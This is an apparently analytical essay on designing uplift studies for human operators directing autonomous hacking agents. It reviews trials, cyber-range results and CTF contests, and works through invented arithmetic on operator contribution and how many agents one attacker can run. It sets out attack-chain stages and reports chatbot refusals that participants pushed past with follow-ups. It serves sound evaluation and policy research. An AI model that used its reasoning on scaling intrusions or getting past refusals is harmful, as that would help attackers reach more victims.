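# Measuring uplift when human operators direct autonomous hacking agents

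## What uplift means when an AI agent does the hacking

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what comparable people achieve without it. Researchers measure it in human uplift studies by giving only some participants access to an AI model and comparing the two groups' results on the same tasks. They usually assume that a person asks a chatbot for help and then does the work. That assumption no longer holds in computer security. With suitable software around it, an AI model can carry out most of an intrusion while a person sets the goal and occasionally steps in, so studies need to test the model working under human supervision.

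### Uplift and the comparison group

Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the different meanings. A paper from RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has tied uplift studies to the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the term for the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve human performance. The Anthropic team that tracks misuse of the company's Claude models uses it to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) judges this by speed, scale and depth.

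RAND's broad sense suits experiments best, as long as measured uplift can be negative. After interviewing 16 researchers who run uplift studies, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, because AI access does not always help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case in which AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex coding tasks, even though they believed it was making them more productive.

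So we can't measure uplift just by asking people whether AI helped them. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't is little better, because the users may be more motivated or skilled to begin with. Ideally, the same person would attempt the same task once with AI and once without, but what they learned on the first attempt would affect the second. Researchers can instead decide at random who gets the AI. The two groups should then start out alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. This lets researchers attribute a later difference between the groups to the AI, which is the reason AISI gives for using random assignment in a study of workplace productivity.

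If 20 of 40 people solve a task with AI and 12 of 40 solve it without AI, the success rates are 50% and 30%, and the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. This is an estimate because chance can put more of the skilled people in one group, especially when the groups are small.

Testing the model by itself does not replace the trial. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but this didn't show whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an eight-week trial in which the research group Active Site tested this with 153 novices. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the workflow under test, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. The novices had to do the laboratory work themselves, and evidently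 they couldn't apply much of what the model knew. An agent working on a computer can carry out the steps itself, without relying on a beginner to do them.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to use them. An agent is a model that uses such a loop to work toward a goal by itself. It plans, runs commands, reads the results and continues.

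In each turn of the loop, the scaffold passes the model its goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a short plan and a command. The scaffold runs that command on a real computer and adds the output, such as a list of files or an error message, to the record. The model then reads the longer record, revises its plan and writes the next command. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. Some scaffolds also let the model start sub-agents, which work on parts of the problem and report back.

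An agent's success rate depends on its model, scaffold and budget together. Developers measure the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the testers capped most tasks at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple scaffold, which kept models comparable over time but understated what they could do. In longer exercises they allowed up to 100 million tokens, and thought performance would probably have kept improving with more.

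The operator is the person who sets the agent's goal and may approve, correct or stop its work. An operator can be an expert who reads every line of output, or someone who types one sentence and leaves the agent to work unsupervised.

### Attack chains and where to practise them

An intrusion usually takes several steps, and security people call the sequence from first access to final objective an attack chain. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides the work into seven stages. The attacker studies the target from outside, gets into one machine and secures a way to stay there. The attacker then obtains passwords or other credentials and uses them to gain higher privileges, such as an administrator's. From there the attacker moves to other machines on the network until the objective is within reach, typically control of the whole network.

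In a study, multi-step attacks behave differently from single tasks because a failure at any step can end the attempt. If someone has a 90% chance of success at each of seven independent steps, their chance of completing all seven is about 48%. At 99% per step, it is about 93%. A modest gain at every step can therefore nearly double the number of completed intrusions, but a large gain at one step doesn't help a person who always gets stuck at another.

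AI may also help more with some steps of an attack than with others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) records arguments on both sides about how much it helps attackers move inside a network. An AI that can automate hours of trial and error could help a great deal, especially for weaker attackers, but trial and error can also set off alarms.

Researchers need safe places to practise hacking, with unambiguous criteria for success. The most common is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security exercise that a player solves by recovering a hidden string of characters called the "flag". Anyone who recovers the flag has succeeded, so scoring requires no judgement. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) says CTFs have become a testbed for AI because they offer controlled conditions and objective scoring. Many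 CTFs exercise one skill and last an hour or an afternoon.

A cyber range is a larger test, in which a player attempts all or a long part of an attack chain on a simulated network of connected machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, with the player starting inside the network. It is easier than a real attack mainly because no defenders respond.

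Agents have become very good at these exercises. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. That range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what they can do rather than what a member of the public would get from them.

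### One task under four conditions

A beginner's CTF might use a practice website for an imaginary bakery, running on a machine with no outside connection. The owner has left an old backup of the site in a public folder. One file in the backup contains the flag, and another contains a decoy, a string that looks like a flag but that the scoring system rejects.

There are four possible conditions, or arms. In the unaided arm, a participant has ordinary tools and the internet but no AI, so she makes every decision and carries out every step herself. She clicks through the site, looks up where people tend to leave old files, finds the backup after some wrong guesses and submits the decoy, which the system rejects. She then goes back, reads more carefully and finds the flag.

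In the chat arm, she can question an AI model but must carry out each action herself. She describes the site, and the chatbot suggests looking for leftover backups and explains how. She then has to search for them, copy the results into the chat and judge whether the advice fits what is on her screen. If she leaves out an important detail, the chatbot cannot inspect the site to find it.

In the directed-agent arm, she types a sentence asking the agent to find the flag. It lists the pages, tries likely folders, opens the backup and presents the decoy as its answer. She thinks the string looks wrong for this competition and tells the agent to keep searching. The agent finds the flag a minute later, with only a goal and one correction from her.

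In the autonomous arm, a researcher gives the agent the same goal in fixed wording, starts the run and does not intervene. The agent submits the decoy and gets the rejection. It may then search again or repeat itself without progress until it runs out of tokens.

| Arm | Who chooses the next step | Who carries it out | Who can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The person | The person | The person |
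| Chat | The person, with advice from the model | The person | The person, or the model if she asks it |
| Directed-agent | Mostly the agent, within the operator's goal and corrections | The agent | The agent or the operator |
| Autonomous | The agent | The agent | The agent |

The last two arms can be hard to tell apart in practice. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave CTF challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. People stepped in only to get around hung processes. Strictly, that is supervision, but it requires no knowledge of hacking.

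### What a comparison of AI with no AI leaves out

Two groups were enough for a basic measure of the uplift from a chatbot. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) used the standard design, giving half the participants AI tools and the other half none. A third group of chatbots working alone was unnecessary, because a chatbot that can only talk would not have solved any tasks.

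If an agent can solve many tasks alone, comparing unaided people with people directing the agent doesn't show how much the operators contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided people solve 20% of a set of tasks and people directing an agent solve 80%. Uplift is 60 percentage points, regardless of how many of those tasks the same agent solves without an operator. If it solves 78% alone, the operators added two points, and almost anyone able to start the agent would have done about as well. If it solves 25%, a handful of human decisions added 55 points. If it solves 88%, the operators lowered the result by eight points.

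The operator contribution is the success rate when people direct the agent minus the success rate when the same agent works alone on the same tasks. This difference is an average across operators, and experts might add a great deal while beginners add nothing. A study that recruits only one kind of operator therefore cannot show whether skill matters.

Attackers already work this way. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In November 2025, the company had documented this arrangement in a suspected state-sponsored campaign, and by September 2026 it had found the same arrangement in every class of attacker it investigated.

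### Who needs to know whether skill still counts

AI developers are the most direct users of uplift results. Several have published frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many of these thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI. Agents also make it harder to treat helping beginners and acting alone as separate thresholds. An agent that needs no help could cross both at once, since a beginner can simply start it.

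The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations, according to Paskov and colleagues. Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to also make developers report the uplift their models may provide. How a regulator should respond to that figure depends on how much the operator's skill contributes to success. If skill hardly matters any more, access to a capable agent becomes the main limit on who can attack. Sperisen and colleagues think that CTF challenges that technically trained people couldn't solve with 2025 chatbots can now be solved by anyone who can install Claude Code. If skill still matters, the larger worry may be an expert who directs many agents at once, whom safeguards designed with beginners in mind could miss.

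Uplift also affects how defenders assess attackers. Investigators used to judge attackers partly by the quality of their attacks, reasoning that difficult work needed a well-funded team. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. In a separate analysis of 832 cases from accounts it had banned, Anthropic also concluded that older ways of separating high-risk from low-risk attackers had lost much of their value, because AI can link many parts of an attack together.

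An agent can replace more than skill, however. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none on new kinds of weakness. The agency judged that the agents' tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave the typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. A study that counts only whether each participant solves one task would not record those gains in speed, cost and persistence as uplift.

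## What trials of AI-assisted hacking have found so far

RAND has produced the two most direct tests so far, a randomised trial of people using chatbots and a re-test of the same challenges with an agent. AISI commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants in two skill tiers, novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a cybersecurity background. The half with AI access used chatbots running OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

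The trial used three attack chains of differing difficulty, each a series of questions. The tasks involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker do something the system's owner did not intend. Participants had eight hours.

### What the chatbots added

In both tiers, the uplift in completing a whole chain was generally too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. Those failures show that a 2025 chatbot wasn't enough to get people like these through a difficult attack in a day, but little else. When almost nobody in either group finishes, measured uplift is close to zero even if AI helped some people get several steps further than they would have alone.

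On the easiest chain, which left more room for a difference, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI access among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. AI may help beginners most, as studies of other kinds of work have found, but the groups were small. If the tiers were equal in size, each had about 40 people with AI and 40 without. If AI made no difference and about 30% of people finished, groups of that size would still differ by 20 points or more in about one trial in 20. The 13-point difference between the tiers is even less certain, because it combines the chance variation in all four groups.

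Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave novices some basic skills, or enough motivation to continue, without making them better at every later step. An early gain could matter more outside a trial, where many would-be attackers presumably give up at the start.

AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not statistically significant either. The ratios cover only people who finished, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have failed, they would probably be slow and raise the AI group's average time. The speed-up for any one person could then be larger than the ratio.

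Half the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could do with the models' safeguards in place. Someone with an unrestricted version of the same models might have gained more.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND published the trial in May 2026. In June, Sperisen and three RAND colleagues reported that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, with human help only when a process hung. The model fees for the whole set came to less than $20.

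This is strong evidence that the tasks had become easy for an agent. By April 2026, a publicly available product could do in under an hour what almost no participants had managed in eight hours with a chatbot.

RAND's re-test is weaker evidence about how much a novice gains. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as an increase in what a user, rather than a model, can do. The re-test had no group of novices to measure, so Sperisen and colleagues inferred what novices could do from how little guidance the agent needed.

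In the earlier trial, people without AI almost never completed the two harder chains, so the uplift from an agent on those chains is roughly the share of novices who could get it to finish them. If nine in ten could install the agent, start it and deal with any problems, uplift would be about 90 percentage points; if only three in ten could, it would be about 30. The easiest chain has less room for uplift because more people could finish it without AI. RAND has not measured what share of novices could get an agent to finish any of the three chains.

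That share could be well below 100%. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find it daunting to install and run Claude Code, though a chatbot can help them. The operator also has to distinguish a hung process from a slow one. A researcher who types a simple prompt probably still knows roughly how long the work should take and that the challenge has a solution. A novice who doesn't know these things might wait an hour for nothing or give up.

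Studies of chatbot users give some reason for caution, because people often get less out of a model than it can achieve alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of biology problems that people solve on a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, autonomous agents likewise outperformed most human teams at a university contest where many players had a chat assistant. An agent requires less input from its user than a chatbot does, so the loss should be smaller when people direct agents, but these studies don't measure that loss.

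The loss may also depend on the task. Unlike a CTF player, someone attacking a real company has to choose a worthwhile target and work out whether the agent's findings are real. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's most cyber-capable models in real-world environments thought the models might still need significant human expertise to work well. This is compatible with RAND's result, since an agent that needs almost no help with a CTF could still need a good deal elsewhere.

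Even as a measure of the agent alone, the re-test also doesn't show how reliably the agent solves each challenge. An agent that succeeds in 60% of attempts has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Measuring its success rate requires repeated runs from the same starting point.

The runs were also not fully separate. One model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money, so its time and cost don't describe an attack from a fresh start. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding in its own right, because real attackers' agents could also build on earlier break-ins that a company had only partly cleaned up. But it is a measurement flaw, which researchers can avoid by restoring the target to its original state before every run.

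### Why the two RAND studies cannot explain the jump

Several things changed between the trial and the re-test, so the difference between their results does not isolate the effect of agents.

| | Trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Interface | Chatbot | Claude Code |
| Who carried out the steps | The participant | The agent |
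| Who gave the instructions | Recruited novices and technical participants | RAND's testers, with simple prompts |
| Result | Share of people who completed a chain | Whether the agent solved each challenge |

Random assignment guards against bias in the trial's comparison between people with and without AI, but not in a comparison between the trial and the re-test, because nobody assigned people at random to one or the other.

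A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether gains come from better models or from agent software. Suppose 2% of novices can finish a hard chain with a 2025 chatbot and 90% could finish it with a 2026 agent, a gain of 88 points. If 70% could finish with a 2026 chatbot, most of the gain comes from better models, and restricting agent software would achieve little. If only 5% could, nearly all of the gain depends on agent software. RAND's two studies are consistent with either case, but a regulator would want to respond to the two cases very differently.

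There may not be a unique way to divide the gain between a stronger model and the ability to act. A weak model that can run commands may get lost after a few steps, while a strong model in a chat window depends on a beginner to copy over the right error message. If success requires both, adding either one alone appears to do nothing, and the whole gain appears to come from whichever is added second.

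Models improved a great deal between the two studies. AISI measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human experts' working time, that a model can complete alone at a given success rate. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than triple between August 2025, when the newest models in RAND's trial were current, and April 2026.

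These results are for models acting alone, so they don't measure how much better a chatbot user would have done with a newer model. They also depend on how long the agent is allowed to work. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. Each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. An agent that can keep working for millions of tokens therefore has an advantage over a chatbot that waits for its user's next message, even if both use the same model.

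Incorrect advice from models, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, held back beginners in the Active Site biology laboratory trial. The trial had seemed to show that they couldn't put a model's good advice into practice, but RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio later reviewed the participants' transcripts. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that the 2025 models had often given incorrect advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The participants in RAND's hacking trial may also have failed partly because their chatbots were wrong. If so, a newer chatbot would have helped them even if it couldn't take actions itself.

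Researchers can isolate the effect of a newer model by randomly assigning people to use an older or newer one on the same task, as METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did for a programming problem. Most people using a chatbot failed RAND's harder hacking challenges, but an agent now solves all the challenges with hardly any help. They would therefore be a poor test of differences between operators, because a skilled operator could add little. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend partly on the defenders' skill.

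### Giving novices code written by a model

A smaller study found clearer gains than RAND did, by measuring partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied low-skilled, opportunistic attackers, known in security slang as "script kiddies". They designed eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt and had experts check that each step was feasible. In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with code generated by mid-2025 language models and others with only the internet.

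Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.16 to 1.71 steps. It narrowly excludes zero, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The code group also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis was less conclusive. Che and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform a randomly chosen person without it, where 50% would mean no effect. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the code may have made no difference. The analysis combined results task by task, and eight tasks is a small number to generalise from.

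The gain in steps fits RAND's finding that novices benefited most at the beginning of an attack chain. Both results suggest that 2025 models helped beginners get further into an attack, but not necessarily complete it. A study that counts only completed attacks would miss much of this progress. Counting steps would capture more of it but could overstate the danger, since an intrusion that stops halfway may not benefit the attacker.

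Weaker participants appeared to benefit most. Among people who completed tasks in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. This could be a real levelling of skill, but part of it could be regression to the mean. If participants were ranked by their scores without the code, some of those at the bottom had just had a bad day and would have done better on their next task anyway.

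Che and colleagues describe the help their participants received as code, although the paper's title refers to AI agents. Their result is therefore best read as evidence about model-written code. It doesn't measure what happens when a novice sets a goal and leaves an agent to carry out the attack.

### One beginner directing an agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) studied only one beginner directing an agent. She was a computer science undergraduate and one of the paper's two authors. She used Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source framework that connects language models to security tools, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. After practising on challenges from another competition, she attempted five challenges from Austria's national cybersecurity contest and solved four.

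Her speed varied a lot. She solved one challenge in an hour, against an average of 2.3 hours among people who had tried the contest, and another in four hours against 7.7. A third took her seven hours, while the others averaged less than two. CAI couldn't use a debugging tool properly on that challenge, so she had to work out a value by hand. She gave up on the remaining one after 20 attempts and ten hours. She generally tried more approaches than the others and spent less time on each, as one would expect when software does much of the typing.

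The hand calculation is the most informative detail about what operators add, because the agent was stuck and a person supplied the missing step. This person had never tried hacking, but she had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems. Schachner and Wachter describe her as "novice-but-skilled" and warn that people without a technical background might not adapt so quickly.

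The comparison group can't serve as an unaided control group. It consisted of 29 volunteers who reported their own results in an online survey, and the solve rates for two of the challenges came from only four people each. Some may also have used AI, since only 31% said they had no experience of using it in their work. Schachner and Wachter sensibly avoid statistical tests and report where the student falls among the respondents. Her results can't be used to estimate uplift, because she didn't attempt comparable challenges without CAI, or to estimate her own contribution, because there were no runs of CAI on its own.

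### No randomised trial of directed agents yet

As of early December 2026, no published randomised trial of hacking appears to include a group that directed autonomous agents, though AI developers may have run such trials internally. The public evidence covers people using chatbots or model-written code, agents working almost alone, and a few people who chose to work with agents.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) comes closest to comparing ways of working. It groups the teams in one track of a 2025 CTF by how autonomous their AI systems were. The 17 teams with a "human-in-the-loop" approach, where people take part in the solving, completed 2.7 challenges on average. Two teams with agents averaged 5.5, and three with a hybrid approach averaged 7.7.

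Hybrid teams appeared to do best and human-in-the-loop teams worst, though the hybrid teams' lead over the agent teams rests on five teams in total, and the best human-in-the-loop team solved eight challenges, more than either agent team. The teams may also have differed in experience and in how much engineering they put into their systems. A team able to build a good hybrid system might well have come out ahead with any approach.

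## Choosing which conditions to compare

A trial can compare people directing an agent with people who have no AI, people who have a chatbot, or the same agent working alone. Each comparison measures a different effect, so researchers have to decide which effect they want to measure before choosing which conditions to fund.

The success rates below are invented figures for novices and experts attempting the same tasks. Every arm that has AI uses the same model. The agent working alone has no operator, so its success rate is the same in both columns.

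| Arm (invented results) | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 10% | 50% |
| Chat | 25% | 65% |
| Directed-agent | 70% | 85% |
| Autonomous | 60% | 60% |

Subtracting one arm from another gives six comparisons, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Question | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed minus unaided | How much does the agent add in total? | +60 | +35 |
| Chat minus unaided | How much does advice add? | +15 | +15 |
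| Directed minus chat | How much does handing over execution add? | +45 | +20 |
| Directed minus autonomous | How much does the operator add? | +10 | +25 |
| Autonomous minus unaided | Can the agent replace the person? | +50 | +10 |
| Autonomous minus chat | Does the agent alone beat a person with a chatbot? | +35 | −5 |

### What each comparison means for policy

Total uplift matters most to a developer deciding whether to release an agent. Here it is larger for novices, who probably also far outnumber experts. If 1,000 novices and 50 experts each made one attempt, the agent would add 600 successes among the novices and about 18 among the experts. However, the experts might choose much more damaging targets, and they still succeed more often than novices when both have the agent, although their lead shrinks from 40 percentage points to 15.

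A trial with only unaided and chat arms would measure 15 points of uplift for both novices and experts. It would not show that an agent helps novices far more than experts.

Some developers might let a model discuss hacking but stop it from carrying out attacks. The difference between the directed and chat conditions estimates that this restriction, if it worked perfectly, would lower success by 45 points among novices and 20 among experts. The same comparison suits a world where nearly everyone already has a chatbot, because it measures what an agent adds. "Handing over execution" is a slightly narrow name for this comparison, since the agent also chooses most of the next steps.

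The operator contribution helps determine whether it is worth monitoring who uses an agent. Novices add only 10 points to what the agent achieves alone, so the main safeguard against them is to control access to the agent. Experts add 25 points, which is a reason to also look for skilled misuse, including by people who have passed an identity check.

The agent alone scores higher on average than either group does unaided, so on average it can replace either. A safeguard that relies on attackers needing a skilled person would fail on these tasks. However, the agent's lead over unaided experts is small and could reverse if the agent had a smaller budget or the experts had more time. Experts with a chatbot also do slightly better than the agent alone, so they would still score 65% if they lost access to the agent.

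Researchers can randomly assign people within each skill group to the three human arms. Because they can't randomly assign expertise, the gap between novices and experts could partly reflect other differences, such as motivation. The autonomous arm needs no participants and is usually the cheapest to add. If money runs short, the chat arm is the one to drop, unless the study is meant to inform a decision about restricting agents but not chatbots.

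Any study's headline figure is ambiguous unless the comparison is stated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for causal claims that includes the people, tasks, type of AI access, comparison condition and study period. For the invented trial, one such claim would be that directing an agent raised novices' success on these tasks by 60 points compared with working without AI. The increase would be 45 points compared with using a chatbot.

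### Whether the person and the agent do better together

Complementarity is the directed-agent success rate minus the success rate of the person alone or the agent alone, whichever is higher. In the invented trial, the agent alone succeeds more often than either novices or experts working alone, so complementarity equals the operator contribution, which is 10 percentage points for novices and 25 for experts.

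The two measures differ when the person is better than the agent. Suppose that on a harder set of tasks experts solve 50% unaided, the agent solves 30% alone, and experts directing it solve 55%. The operator contribution is 25 points, the gain over the agent alone, but complementarity is only 5 points because the agent adds little to what the experts can already solve.

Outside hacking, experiments have found uplift on average when people work with AI, but not complementarity. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results from different tasks, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI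 working alone.

Combinations of people and AI outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better alone, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. One experiment used the same set-up for several tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI scored 69%, which is an uplift of 14 points but a complementarity of −4. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%, a complementarity of +9. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

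The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, with small human checks, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons could test complementarity, because most experiments had no AI-only condition. In those 171, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone.

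These results are a reason for caution in hacking studies, but they can't be used to predict what those studies will find. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, whereas the operator of a hacking agent leaves most decisions to the agent. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, but this finding was exploratory, and division of labour had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

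There is some reason to expect people and agents to complement each other in hacking, because they tend to fail at different things. At the university contest in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, agents solved a larger share of the cryptography and forensics challenges than human teams did. The human teams were about 10 points ahead on reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code).

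Even a positive score may not come from the human and the agent working together. In the invented trial, unaided experts fail 50% of the tasks and the agent fails 40%. If those failures are unrelated, both fail on 20% of tasks, so an expert and an agent working separately would solve 80% between them. Experts directing the agent solve 85%, only 5 points more. By the same calculation, a novice and an agent working separately would solve 64%, compared with the 70% that novices solve when directing the agent. In practice, hard tasks tend to be hard for both humans and agents, which would lower both benchmarks.

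In small studies, random variation makes measured complementarity too low on average. If people alone and the agent alone both have a true success rate of 60%, and each is tested in 40 independent attempts, the higher of the two measured rates will average about 64%, so measured complementarity will average about 4 points too low.

### Tasks the agent always solves

When the agent solves every task on its own, the operator contribution can't be positive. This may now be true of the challenges that Sperisen and colleagues re-tested. Total uplift then mostly reflects how hard the tasks are for people without AI. If everyone in the invented trial succeeded with the agent, uplift would be 90 points for novices and 50 for experts.

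These tasks are still useful for measuring time and cost, or for checking whether novices can get an agent running. But to learn what operators add, researchers need tasks that the agent sometimes fails. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottlenecks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

An average success rate can also hide how the agent's failures are spread across tasks. An agent that scores 60% might always solve 60 tasks in 100 and never solve the other 40. In that case, experts who reach 85% are solving at least 25 tasks that the agent never solves alone. Or the agent might have a 60% chance on every task, so that running it twice would succeed 84% of the time. An expert who raises the rate to 85% would then help about as much as a second attempt. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running the agent several times on each task, and they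 should allow the same number of attempts with and without an operator.

This problem arose in the university contest. The best autonomous agent solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. The researchers then asked the agent's developers to guide it on the five challenges it had failed. With their guidance, it solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the contest.

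The measured operator contribution is about 12 points, but the study did not compare it with further unguided attempts, so some of the gain could have come from trying again. The agent had already had up to three attempts at each challenge, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Because the developers returned only to failed challenges, they could not have turned a success into a failure.

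The operator's actions also matter. On one of the two challenges, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. An operator experienced in reverse engineering told it to examine the code instead and later prompted it to look more widely. The operator also supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. The advice took expertise, but a better-equipped test machine could have made supplying the file unnecessary.

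Retrying doesn't help much if the new attempt builds on earlier mistakes. Some low-scoring players at the contest kept asking their chat assistant, in the same conversation, to solve a whole challenge. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' efforts overall, although the players may have resorted to it on the challenges they found hardest.

### Operators who make the agent worse

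AI can greatly improve a person's results even when it would do better alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models outscored those without on seven of eight sets of problems. But on a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, was an exception, with novices using models scoring 28% and the best model alone scoring 21%. A few participants had found questions from that exam online, which may explain some of the novices' advantage.

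Those novices were using chatbots. Someone directing a hacking agent could worsen its results in other ways, for example by stopping a slow run that was about to succeed or insisting on a mistaken theory. An average improvement can hide this. Suppose the agent reliably solves 60 of 100 tasks on its own. Novices who turn 16 of its failures into successes and 6 of its successes into failures would solve 70, the same as novices who fix 10 failures and cause none. Only the first group would do better by learning when not to intervene.

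A negative operator contribution is therefore not very reassuring. If novices directing the agent scored 45% and the agent alone scored 60%, a developer who reported only the 45% would understate the danger, because novices could reach 60% just by interfering less, and some would presumably discover this with practice. The higher of the two rates is safer to use when judging risk.

### One person running many agents

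Two measures show how much one person can get done, which success rates don't measure. Success per operator-hour is the number of completed tasks divided by the hours operators spent on them, including time watching and waiting. Targets handled per operator is the number of separate targets one person works on in a set period, whether or not the attacks succeed.

Suppose an expert in the invented trial needs a full eight-hour day for an unaided attempt, and an agent's run takes two hours. She can direct one agent at a time or six at once. With six, she gives each less attention, and her success rate falls from 85% to 65%. She can also spend two minutes starting each agent and then ignore it.

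| Way of working (invented) | Targets per day | Success rate | Successes per day | Successes per operator-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Directing one agent | 4 | 85% | 3.4 | 0.43 |
| Directing six agents | 24 | 65% | 15.6 | 1.95 |
| Starting agents and leaving them | 240 | 60% | 144 | 18 |

A study that reported only success rates would show a 20-point drop when the expert goes from one agent to six, even though she completes more than four times as many attacks. The last row assumes that she has 240 suitable targets and can afford to run about 60 agents at a time. If so, supervision is a poor use of her day. An attacker who would accept any victim gains most by starting as many agents as possible, while one who wants a particular company has good reason to supervise closely because there is only one target.

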